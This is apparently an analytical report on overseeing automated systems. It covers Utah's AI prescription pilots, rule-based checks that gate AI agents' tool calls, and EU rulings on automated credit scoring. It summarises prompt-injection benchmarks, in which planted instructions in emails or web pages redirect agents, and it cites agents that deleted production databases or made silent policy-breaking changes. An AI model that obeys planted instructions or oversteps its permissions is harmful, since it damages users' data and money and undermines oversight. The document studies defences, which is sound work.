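If the system can't read the label or match the name at the identity step, it turns Carl away and gives him an address for technical support. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician licensed in Utah. Carl can ask for a physician at any point, and so can his pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI.

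The Surescripts comparison is a strong check because its data don't come from the AI. If the software misreads 10 mg as 40 mg, the pharmacy record will probably expose the mistake. Referral for medical complexity is a weaker check because a warning sign that the AI overlooks in Carl's answers won't trigger a referral.

In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed a stricter rule for three drugs that prevent blood clots (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026). The AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and a yes to any of these would send the patient to a physician. This leaves the AI less to judge, but it still has to understand the answers. For example, a patient who says his stools have been "a bit dark lately" may be describing internal bleeding.

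Doctronic must log every decision point and send the state monthly reports on how often the AI's decisions matched physicians', with separate rates for approvals and refusals. But its agreement with the state exempts the AI from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. The agreement also protects physicians from discipline for being the named prescriber on renewals they had no part in.

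Injured patients can still sue. The agreement requires Doctronic to have "financial resources" but doesn't specifically require malpractice insurance. According to the state's memo, Doctronic's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and capped each claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The state proposed deleting the denial and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. It banned such terms in Nolla's contract from the start, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

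### New prescriptions for acne

Nolla's AI has more to decide, because no doctor has already diagnosed the patient and chosen a drug. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the process, based on the company's account. Adults in Utah verify their identity, fill out a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. Within about 15 minutes, the AI produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

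The drug list is correspondingly narrower. The pilot covers only topical treatments, which patients put on their skin (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). That excludes isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects. If the AI misjudges a patient's acne, she may get a cream that irritates her skin or does nothing.

### Three stages of human review

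Both pilots start with a physician approving every prescription and reduce the amount of review later:

| | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (acne) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, by two physicians independently |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
| Review of a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or referral |
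| Condition for moving on | Consistent safety, with no numerical target in the agreement | 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval |

Nolla's targets are clearer, but easier to meet than they sound. During the first stage, physicians stop any bad prescription they notice, so the absence of serious harm reflects their work as well as the AI's. With 100 patients, a 95% target also allows five disagreements, so an AI that physicians would disagree with 8% of the time in the long run would still have about an 18% chance of passing.

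An agreement rate also counts every disagreement equally. Suppose one AI reviews 100 patients and refuses ten whom the physicians would have treated, but agrees with the physicians on the rest. Another AI approves all 100, including four for whom the drug is dangerous. If the target counts refusals, the cautious AI fails with 90% and the dangerous one passes with 96%. Reporting approvals and refusals separately, as Doctronic must, avoids this problem.

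### What a clean record can show

Suppose physicians review *n* patients and find no errors. The true error rate, *p*, may still be above zero, because a run of good cases can be luck. Statisticians commonly calculate a 95% upper bound, the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*

The last column below applies each bound to 20,000 later patients, each with one prescription. Fortune (2026) reported that Doctronic's founders thought tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year.

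| Patients reviewed without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors this would allow among 20,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 590 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 238 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 119 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 48 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 |

The actual number of errors could be far lower than this upper bound, but the early stages can't rule out rates that would matter for a dangerous drug. Suppose one renewal in 2,000 puts a patient in hospital. That would be ten people among 20,000 patients, yet a review of the first 1,250 would find no such case more than half the time. To show that the rate is below one in 2,000, Doctronic would need about 6,000 patients without a single case.

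For acne creams, an upper bound of 0.6% may be good enough, because most errors would do little damage. The best argument for a restrictive drug list is that it can exclude drugs that cause rare, severe harm, which a review of a few hundred patients would probably miss.

The bounds also assume that the AI does equally well with every drug. Doctronic's list has 192 drugs in nine classes, with only five drugs in the clot-preventing class. If the first 250 patients were spread evenly over the list, about seven would take one of those five. With no errors in seven patients, the upper bound is 35%. Dinsmore describes a stricter plan, in which physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. That would lower the bound for clot-preventing drugs to 1.2%, but the signed agreement sets the total at 250 patients across all classes.

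Reviewers can miss errors too. If a physician overlooks one error in five, finding none in 250 prescriptions puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 1.5% instead of 1.2%. Two independent reviewers, as at Nolla, should miss fewer. Reviewers' attention may drop after dozens of good prescriptions in a row, much as it does with sepsis alerts. The companies could measure how often physicians miss errors by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the queue.

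Once review falls to a 10% sample, reviewers will miss most errors. Suppose Nolla's AI issues 2,000 prescriptions a month and makes two serious errors. The sample has a 19% chance of including at least one of them, and that chance would take more than three months to reach 50%. Nolla also requires a physician to review every reported side effect, which helps considerably if patients notice the effects and report them.

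### When the AI changes

All of these calculations assume that the AI stays the same, but Doctronic plans to update its safety settings regularly and feed clinical outcomes back into training. The agreement's review stages don't restart the count after an update.

Suppose a company replaces its model after 300 patients, and physicians have found no errors by the 500th. Only 200 patients have used the new model, so the upper bound on its error rate is 1.5%, not 0.6%. The first 300 still provide some evidence about the new model if the change was small, but Sculley and colleagues argued that even a small change to a learned model can have unexpected effects.

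Restarting physician review from the first patient after every update would be safest, but it would discourage a company from fixing faults. Replay, the method that could have exposed Equifax's stuck date, would take less work. This means rerunning stored cases through the updated system and having physicians review only those where the decision changed. If 12 of 500 decisions changed, the review would take a few hours.

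Replay works less well for an interview than for a credit file. The new model's interview might include a question that the old one's didn't, and Carl's answer wouldn't be in the log. It might also omit a question that had been revealing problems. So a company would still need to fully review some new cases after any update that changes the interview.

All parties must sign a written approval for any change to Nolla's safety plan. Whether a new version of the model requires this approval depends on how precisely the plan describes the current version.

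### Results so far

About three months after Doctronic's launch, the state had received two monthly reports and no notice of a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Where the AI and the physicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the state judged that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely.

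The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated slide deck, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the AI generally erred on the side of caution. Agreement between physicians is a sensible benchmark, because two good doctors may decide differently about the same patient. But the slides give neither the rates nor the number of cases, and the AI's mistakes could be worse than the physicians' even if the rates of disagreement are similar.

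Deseret News (2026) reported that Doctronic's system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, which is the company's best-known figure. It comes from a study that compared the AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video visits, a different setting from the Utah pilot. The AI and the clinicians chose the same top diagnosis in 81% of cases. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study, which didn't test whether the AI can tell when a long-standing prescription has become unsafe.

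The pilot was still in its first stage in May 2026, about five months after it began. Either fewer than 250 patients had used it or the state was holding it back. In either case, it was far from reaching the tens of thousands the founders had hoped for. The state said it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits, though it had heard favourable comments about the system's round-the-clock availability and support for several languages. In October the state announced partnerships with outside evaluators, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements*.

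### Doctors' objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the renewal pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision because a doctor has to consider side effects, new drug interactions and whether the dose is still right (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Patients who keep renewing without that assessment could stay on outdated treatment for years. The members also complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live.

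The state refused the next day. Officials wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was reviewing every renewal, several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and patients must still see a physician at regular intervals. The physician's review of every renewal is a good reason not to stop the pilot in April, but it doesn't answer the board's concern about the later stages, when the AI would send renewals to pharmacies before any physician had reviewed them.

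The board's expertise might have improved the drug list. The original list included flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones, and it remained there after the pre-launch review. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards commented publicly, the state recommended in a memo that flecainide be removed, and according to the slides, one drug has since been taken off the list. Correcting an entry fixes every later case it applies to, as with Cigna's list of codes.

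Critics also object that the AI has too little information about the patient. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the criticism that the AI, unlike a pharmacist, can't measure the blood pressure of somebody who wants more lisinopril. Surescripts shows that Carl collected his pills, but not that a blood test last month found his kidneys failing. If Carl doesn't know about the result or forgets to mention it, the AI may renew the drug without breaking any rule. A physician who sees only what the AI collected would probably agree with the renewal, so the agreement rate wouldn't reveal the problem either.

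In its memo, the state accepts that long-term records matter most for chronic conditions, which are the ones this pilot treats. But it argues that many ordinary renewals also happen without full records. In Utah, for example, a pharmacist can give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own file. The state adds that the list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. However, it weakens this second argument by proposing, in the same memo, to require laboratory results for several drugs on the list, including the clot-preventing drug apixaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone.

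The state considered requiring Doctronic either to obtain a patient's records or to give the patient a free video appointment with a clinician. Instead, it required Doctronic only to recommend these options, and patients can decline both if they give a reason. Part of the memo's justification is that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and so may have no records to retrieve. But those patients could have taken the free appointment, so the stricter rule would have excluded only people who refused that too.

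## Rule-based checks on an agent's actions: designs and test results

A company can put rule-based software between an agent and its tools. The software allows or blocks each tool call before it runs, whatever the agent's instructions were. The agents that deleted production databases either had no such software or had software that allowed the deletion. Researchers tested many designs in 2026, and most blocked nearly all the violations they had rules for, but some also blocked most of the agent's useful work.

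### A simple program that can overrule a complex one

The Simplex architecture, which long predates language models, lets engineers use a controller they can't fully trust. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that normally runs the machine but that nobody can guarantee is safe, a much simpler controller that can get the machine out of trouble, and a monitor that decides which of the two is in charge. Engineers first used the design to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for learned controllers, because tests before release can't anticipate everything such a controller will do.

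Runtime assurance is the general term for safeguards that work while a system is running. For example, the F-16 fighter has software that predicts the aircraft's path. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the software takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up. The complex controller it overrides is usually the pilot.

This design appeals because engineers only have to verify the simple parts. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing AI advice in industry, notes that a version called Black-Box Simplex doesn't even require access to the complex part. That suits language models, which even their developers only partly understand.

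An agent mostly acts in separate steps, which makes it easier to guard than an aircraft in one respect. An aircraft needs control at every moment, so its monitor must have a safe controller to hand over to. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) contrasts the usual shields around continuous controllers with a gate that each proposed change must pass. If a gate refuses a payment, no money moves, and a clerk can review the case later.

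Safe behavior is harder to define for an agent than for an aircraft. A programmer can set a minimum height above the ground, but no formula determines whether an insurer should pay a claim. *ADMITBench* therefore keeps the separation between an untrusted part and an independent check but doesn't claim the formal guarantees of Simplex, and *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting such ideas to language models an open question. The check also needs reliable data. The National Academies warn that a detector will make errors of its own if it relies on a learned component.

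### A $12,000 payment for a $120 lock

Suppose a burglar breaks Omar's front door lock, a locksmith replaces it for $120.00, and Omar sends the invoice to his insurer. (Omar and the insurer's checks are invented.) The insurer's agent reads a scan of the invoice, misses the decimal point and proposes this tool call:

```
tool:      pay_claim
claim:     "H-20417"
payee:     "Dale Locksmiths"
amount:    12000
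currency:  "USD"
```

The call goes through eight checks before any money moves:

| Check | An error it would catch | The $12,000 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Format | A missing payee | Passes |
| Type and unit | An amount in cents where the program expects dollars | Passes |
| Range | A negative amount, or one above $50,000 | Passes |
| Permission | A payment by an agent that may only read claims | Passes |
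| Written policy | A payment on a claim that nobody has approved | Passes |
| Claim record | An amount that differs from the total on file | Stopped, if the total on file is right |
| Second model | A payment that doesn't fit the documents | Probably stopped |
| Human approval | Anything the clerk notices | Depends on what the screen shows |

Developers can guarantee that a call has a valid format by restricting the model, as it writes, to text that fits a template. An amount will then always be a number, but it could still be 12000 when it should be 120. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) treats whether a call is well-formed and whether it is permitted as separate questions. Its software stopped 1,702 calls on a customer-service benchmark, only 551 of which had an invalid form. Most of the others were well-formed but broke another rule.

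The unit check would not catch the error in Omar's amount, which is in the correct unit but has the wrong digits. If another program had supplied the amount as 12,000 cents, with a label, the check could have converted it to $120.

A tighter range or permission would also stop the payment. The insurer could limit locksmiths' bills to $1,000, but it would then refuse the bill for an occasional large job and still pay $950 on a $95 invoice.

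Written policy often concerns the order of events and the source of data. One rule in *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) requires an airline agent to take its refund amount from a reservation it has looked up. A similar rule would stop the insurer's agent from making up an amount. But Omar's $12,000 did come from the invoice, and a rule about a number's source doesn't test whether the agent copied it correctly.

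Comparing the payment with the claim record is the best check for this mistake, provided that the agent didn't fill in the record. If Omar typed $120 into the claim form, the two amounts differ and the software refuses the payment. If the agent filled in the record from the same scan, both amounts are $12,000 and the comparison finds no error. Sankar and colleagues reduce this risk by taking facts only from the live database, never from the agent's statements.

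A second model can compare the payment with the documents, but it may misread the same faint decimal point. It can also get simple facts wrong. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review about 160 calls by an airline or retail agent and compared its verdicts with those of a rule-based checker. The verdicts differed on 77 calls. In 30 of these, the records showed that the model was wrong. For example, it classed bookings made 23 hours earlier as too old for a 24-hour cancellation window. The rule-based checker was wrong in three, and nearly all the rest were disagreements over how to interpret the policy.

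The clerk comes last, and she may well approve the payment if the screen shows only "Pay $12,000 to Dale Locksmiths?", because home insurers often make payments of that size. She would spot the mistake at once if the screen also showed the invoice. Presentation also mattered in a user study in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025), where participants reviewed changes to rules about who may access a computer system. A readable description of what the rules allowed raised their accuracy on the hardest part from 39% to 93%.

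### Tests on airline and retail policies

Many of the recent experiments use τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a phone company. The agent gets a written policy and tools that read or change a database. In each task it must either refuse a request or make the right change, and the score depends mainly on the final state of the database, according to *PolicyGuide* (2026).

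The airline's tools will carry out almost any well-formed call, even one that the policy forbids. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that when GPT-4o mini, a small model, failed on the airline tasks, 78% of the failures were silent and left the database wrong. They wrote four short checks, such as one that blocks a cancellation unless the fare, timing and insurance rules allow it. The model completed 29.6% of tasks without the checks and 42.0% with them. A repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain.

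The checks helped the agent do more useful work. When the agent made a forbidden change to the database, it usually failed the task, but when a check blocked the change, the agent could try something else. The checks also made the agent more consistent. It completed 26% of tasks on all five attempts with them, compared with 8% without them. The checks took almost no time because they added no model calls.

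The researchers used the same 50 tasks to write the checks and to test them, so the result probably overstates how well the checks work. They also tested the checks on some retail tasks, where the shop's own tools already refuse many forbidden changes. The success rate there fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, but the drop could be chance, and a bug in one of the checks explains much of it. A check in front of a tool adds little if the company can build the same rule into the tool itself.

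Writing rules by hand takes time, so Yu and colleagues had a language model turn the policies into rules. They measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, because testing a system against its own rules would be circular. The share of changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tests and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail tests. Task success rose from 39.2% to 47.6% for the airline and fell from 52.4% to 50.2% in retail, but neither difference was statistically significant for a single attempt.

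The 66.3% figure depends on how one reads the policy, which requires agents to get a customer's confirmation before making a change. The researchers required a separate "yes" for each change. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent has announced together, the figure is 36.8%, and the rules still reduce it to 2.6%.

In Yu and colleagues' tests, each rule-based decision took about three microseconds, and an average conversation lasted 21.3 seconds with the rules and 20.1 without. When a second model reviewed every change instead, the average rose to 37.1 seconds. The agent completed about as many tasks with a strong reviewing model as with the rules, but fewer with a weaker one.

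He and colleagues provide the widest comparison, with 207 tasks and four models. In their own system, Soteria, the agent first writes a plan, and a program that checks proofs tests every path through the plan against the rules. A monitor then checks each call as the agent makes it. If the monitor refuses one, the plan shows the agent what else it could do. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6 on the airline tasks:

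| Safeguard | Tasks completed without a violation | Runs without a violation | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 82% | $0.32 |
| NeMo Guardrails (a second model) | 54% | 82% | $0.33 |
| AgentSpec (fixed rules) | 56% | 86% | $0.34 |
| Agent Behavioral Contracts (fixed rules) | 50% | 84% | $0.33 |
| Soteria (plan and fixed rules) | 88% | 100% | $0.80 |

The 100% is weaker evidence than the improvement in completed tasks, because the monitor enforces the same rules that the researchers used to count violations. Completion still rose from 64% to 88% on the benchmark's own score, which ignores violations. Planning more than doubles the system's cost here, since the agent writes a new plan each time the customer replies. On a set of long office tasks that needed only one plan, Soteria cost less than half as much as running the agent without a safeguard, but it completed only 18.6%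 of the tasks. The agent completed 30.2% without a safeguard, though most of those runs included a violation.

*AgentSpec* (2025) describes a rule language that did much better in its developers' own tests. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when a household robot is about to pour a liquid, the software checks the target against a list of things that are allowed to get wet, and stops the robot if the target is a laptop. The rules cut the share of dangerous instructions that the robot carried out from up to 79% in a category to zero, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a condition took one to three milliseconds. People had written the rules from descriptions of the dangers in the test, which probably explains much of the difference from the airline result.

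Sankar and colleagues used formal logic to write parts of the τ²-bench policies as 45 rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They then proved that the program that applies the rules does exactly what the rules mean. Agents made at least 33 forbidden changes without these checks and none with them. Task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance. The proof guarantees only that the software follows the rules, so if a programmer translated the airline's policy wrongly, the software will consistently enforce the mistake.

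A score based on the final database can also hide violations. An agent that changes an address without verifying the customer's identity gets a perfect score if the customer is genuine. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports tests on CXBench, a benchmark that checks how agents reach their results in regulated customer service, including banking. In 80.1% of the runs with the right outcome, the agent had not followed the required process.

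### Tests with planted instructions

Omar's agent made its mistake without an attacker's involvement. Attackers can also plant instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads, which is called prompt injection. The AgentDojo benchmark gives agents everyday tasks in banking, travel and office work, and plants such instructions in what they read. Researchers measure how often the attacks succeed and how much of the ordinary work the agents still complete.

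*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits an agent's permissions to what its current task requires. A model uses the user's request to write a list of allowed calls, and fixed software blocks all others. The model can propose changes to the list as the agent learns more. A program that solves logical constraints checks whether each change would allow anything new, and a change needs approval only if it would. Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on an agent that used GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before.

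Yu and colleagues repeated the banking part with a smaller model, which both ran the agent and wrote Progent's lists. The attack success rate fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 79.2% to 62.5%. A weaker model may write worse lists. *Sapien* (2026) describes a typical failure, in which the list leaves out a tool for reading data that the agent turns out to need.

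A more radical design, CaMeL, keeps the user's trusted request apart from everything the agent reads, so that untrusted text can't change the plan. Yu and colleagues report that it stopped every attack for some models but reduced useful work by 3 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model.

The most informative results on lost work come from Yu and colleagues' own rules, which they tested in all four of AgentDojo's settings:

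| Setting | Attacks that succeed, without → with rules | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 70.5% → 0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Email, calendar and files | 7.3% → 0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |

The rules are similar in each setting, and most stop the agent from sending something to a person or place the user didn't name. In the chat setting, legitimate tasks often require the agent to find a name in a document and write to that person, and the rules block this too.

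Omar's insurer would have the same problem, because he may never mention the locksmith's bank account, which appears only on the invoice. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a strict list of approved payees and found that the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%, because the list blocked a legitimate first payment to somebody new. The two recent models in that test had resisted every attack without a safeguard, so for them the list prevented no successful attacks. The test had only 20 cases for each combination of model and safeguard.

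Sankar and colleagues report an even larger loss on another benchmark, where their agents had permission to read data but not to change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the phone company's tasks, which rarely require a change, the agents completed about 75% either way. The loss therefore came mainly from withholding permissions that the work required, rather than from the formal logic.

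None of these checks covers harm done by words alone. For example, an agent can give a patient bad medical advice without making any tool call that the software could refuse.

### What the agent does after a refusal

Refusing an action doesn't complete the task. In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, the agent received the same refusal repeatedly and failed all five attempts. Explaining the refusal helps. When Sankar and colleagues' software named the broken rule and added a hint, refused calls fell from 983 to 719, and the share of cases in which agents met the missing requirement and completed the action rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. That share is still small, though many of the refused actions were ones that no agent should complete.

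*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a larger benefit. Letting an agent continue after a refusal raised the share of useful work by 16 percentage points on one benchmark without letting more attacks succeed.

Software can sometimes find the correction itself. Sankar and colleagues searched for small changes that would make a refused call acceptable, such as sending a refund to the original payment card. They looked at 252 refusals that a different value might have fixed and found an acceptable change for 88, typically in two milliseconds. They ran the search on stored cases, and no agent has used it yet. Omar's insurer should be careful with such a tool, because lowering the amount to $1,000 might satisfy a limit on locksmiths' bills even though he is owed only $120.

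### How errors combine across checks

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that no single enforcement layer can make an agent safe. Omar's payment supports this, since five of the eight checks let it through. But adding checks has drawbacks, and the benefit can be much smaller than it seems.

Take the cost first. If each of *n* checks wrongly refuses a share *w* of correct payments, and they do so independently, the share that at least one of them refuses is:

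1 − (1 − *w*)ⁿ

If each check wrongly refuses 2% of correct payments (*w* = 2%), three checks together refuse 5.9% of them and six refuse 11.4%. A job that takes five tool calls, each with six checks, would have at least one call wrongly refused 45% of the time.

The benefit depends on whether the checks miss the same things. Suppose each check alone misses 20% of wrong payments. If their misses are independent, three checks together miss 0.2³, or 0.8%. Now suppose that 10% of wrong payments get past every check, perhaps because all of them rely on the same misread invoice. If *s* is this share and *q* is the chance that a check misses any other wrong payment, then *n* checks together miss:

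*s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*ⁿ

With *s* at 10% and *q* at 11.1%, each check alone still misses 20%, so tests of the individual checks would look the same as before. The combined results are very different:

| | Three checks | Six checks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments missed, if misses are independent | 0.8% | 0.006% |
| Wrong payments missed, with a shared blind spot | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Correct payments refused | 5.9% | 11.4% |

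If the checks all miss the same kinds of cases, going from three checks to six nearly doubles the wrongful refusals and catches almost nothing more. The insurer would do better to add one check that uses different data.

Yu and colleagues found that their hand-written rules for measuring violations missed certain refunds to the wrong card and exchanges of an item for itself. The rules that the agent had to obey didn't cover these cases either. When the researchers added the two missing rules to the measuring set, the measured share of the retail agent's changes that broke the policy rose from 3.3% to 6.9%.

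Both sets of rules also made the opposite mistake of refusing some cabin upgrades on basic economy tickets that the airline's policy allows, so the measuring rules counted all 228 refusals in a replay of the airline conversations as correct. The researchers found these problems by comparing the rules' verdicts with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and then checking the records. The model made more factual errors than the rules did, but it was useful because its errors were different.

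The National Academies recommend that one team write a system's requirements and another write its tests. They also suggest having several teams write the requirements independently. Disagreements between those teams can reveal an assumption that one of them never questioned.

### When to ask a person

People usually have to review wrongful refusals. Suppose 50 of an insurer's 10,000 payments are wrong, and the six checks with the shared blind spot send everything they refuse to a clerk. She gets 45 wrong payments and about 1,136 correct ones, so only one case in 26 is a real mistake. She may develop the same alert fatigue as people who deal with sepsis warnings or coding agents' permission requests. She may also assume that the six checks have already dealt with anything serious.

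One remedy is to ask for approval less often. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of the changes to an agent's permissions would have allowed something new and therefore needed approval. The software applied the others automatically because they could only reduce what the agent might do. If an insurer could limit questions to 6% of 2,000 payments a day, a clerk who spent two minutes on each would need four hours, compared with about 67 hours to review all 2,000.

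Shi and colleagues also compared ways of handling those requests. Attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time when the software approved every request automatically, and never when a person reviewed the initial permissions and each request. A careful reviewer can therefore add protection, but the experiment doesn't show how careful a reviewer would be after a month of requests that were nearly all fine.

### Are written checks just as brittle?

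A check is also rule-based automation, so it will fail in cases its designers didn't foresee, as the insurer's rule about policy start dates did after a merger.

The experiments provide plenty of evidence for this objection. In Yu and colleagues' study, the language model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the tools for logging in. Another rule blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the phone company's agent should send them. When the rules weren't tested automatically, 8 of the 14 for the airline could never have worked properly. *AgentSpec* reports that a model asked to prevent dangerous pouring banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant.

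Ordinary automation may do the wrong thing in a case nobody foresaw. A check can instead refuse any action it has no rule for and leave the case to a clerk. Sankar and colleagues also refuse a call if the data needed to judge it are missing. Reddy and colleagues let a call go ahead if one of their checks crashes. That avoids extra refusals, but a payment program should probably fail closed, refusing the call when a check crashes. Falling back on an older copy of the data, or failing stale, suited Cloudflare's feature file, but it could cause a payment program to pay a claim twice if the old record didn't show the first payment.

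Refusing actions by default makes brittle rules less dangerous, but the rules remain brittle. If a badly written rule blocks the correct payment, Omar still has to wait for his $120, and people will probably soon switch off a check that refuses most ordinary work.

Checks can also be much narrower than the automation they guard. The insurer's agent has to handle emails, invoices and upset customers, while the check on Omar's payment only has to compare two numbers. Sankar and colleagues' three policies total 583 lines, which one person can read in an afternoon. For each benchmark, He and colleagues spent a few hours on the rules, though they had to correct some of them when they examined the results.

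Logs show which checks are worth keeping. Reddy and colleagues compared each refusal by five candidate checks with the correct solution to the task:

| Check | Refusals | Justified | Wrongful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Basic economy tickets | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 |

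Overall, 80% of the refusals were justified. Without the baggage check, which caused 40 of the 63 wrongful refusals, the figure would be 92%. Spotting this requires a table that separates the results by rule. A company can keep such a table for its own checks if it logs the rule behind each refusal and has somebody review a sample.

Finally, a company can test a new rule on old cases before putting it into use. Yu and colleagues replayed recorded conversations in which the agent had completed its task successfully, and checked which calls a rule would have blocked. This exposed the faulty rule about overdue bills, which would have blocked 47 of 49 requests for payment. The method is weaker for rare actions. One of the airline's tools didn't appear in any successful conversation, so the replay couldn't test the rule for it.

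Past incidents make good test cases too. The insurer can store Omar's $12,000 payment and require every later version of its checks to refuse it. It should also store some correct payments of the same size, such as $12,000 for a new roof. If it stored only mistakes, a check that refused every payment would get a perfect score.

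## Who answers for the outcome: courts and regulators on mixed systems

Even a well-checked system will sometimes wrongly refuse a loan or send the wrong payment, and the person harmed may find that each company involved can blame another. The supplier of a score can say it only provided information, and the company that bought the score can say it relied on a specialist. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this argument in 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA.

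### The score or the refusal

The CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase some she thought wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined how it calculates scores, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU for guidance.

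The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA if the lender was the only one that had made a decision.

The CJEU tested SCHUFA's credit scoring against the three conditions of Article 22. First, there must be a decision, a word the CJEU read broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring did. Third, the decision must significantly affect the person. On this point the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a loan in "almost all cases" when the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that calculating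 a score is itself a decision under Article 22 when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The court also wanted to close a gap in the right to an explanation that comes with Article 22 decisions. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank could not give her one because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA arrives at a score.

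As a result, a bureau may calculate such a score only if an exception applies: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law qualified, because it regulated how lenders use scores but not how bureaus calculate them.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. Suppose two banks buy the same score from SCHUFA. One refuses 97% of applicants with low scores, while the other reads their bank statements and refuses 55%. The score is probably a decision for the first bank's applicants and may not be for the second's, although SCHUFA supplied the same score to both. The court did not specify what refusal rate would make a score a decision. A bureau therefore has to know what its clients do with its scores, which makes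 the "undeclared consumers" that Sculley and colleagues warned about a legal problem as well as a technical one.

A high refusal rate is also imperfect evidence, since people with low scores often have other problems that would lead a lender to refuse them. Comparing applicants just above and just below the bank's threshold would be more informative. If the bank refuses 8% of those slightly above it and 95% of those slightly below, the score is determining the outcome, because the two groups are otherwise nearly alike.

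### What a scorer has to explain

The CJEU considered explanations of automated decisions again in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as insufficient. A court had found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the GDPR by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025).

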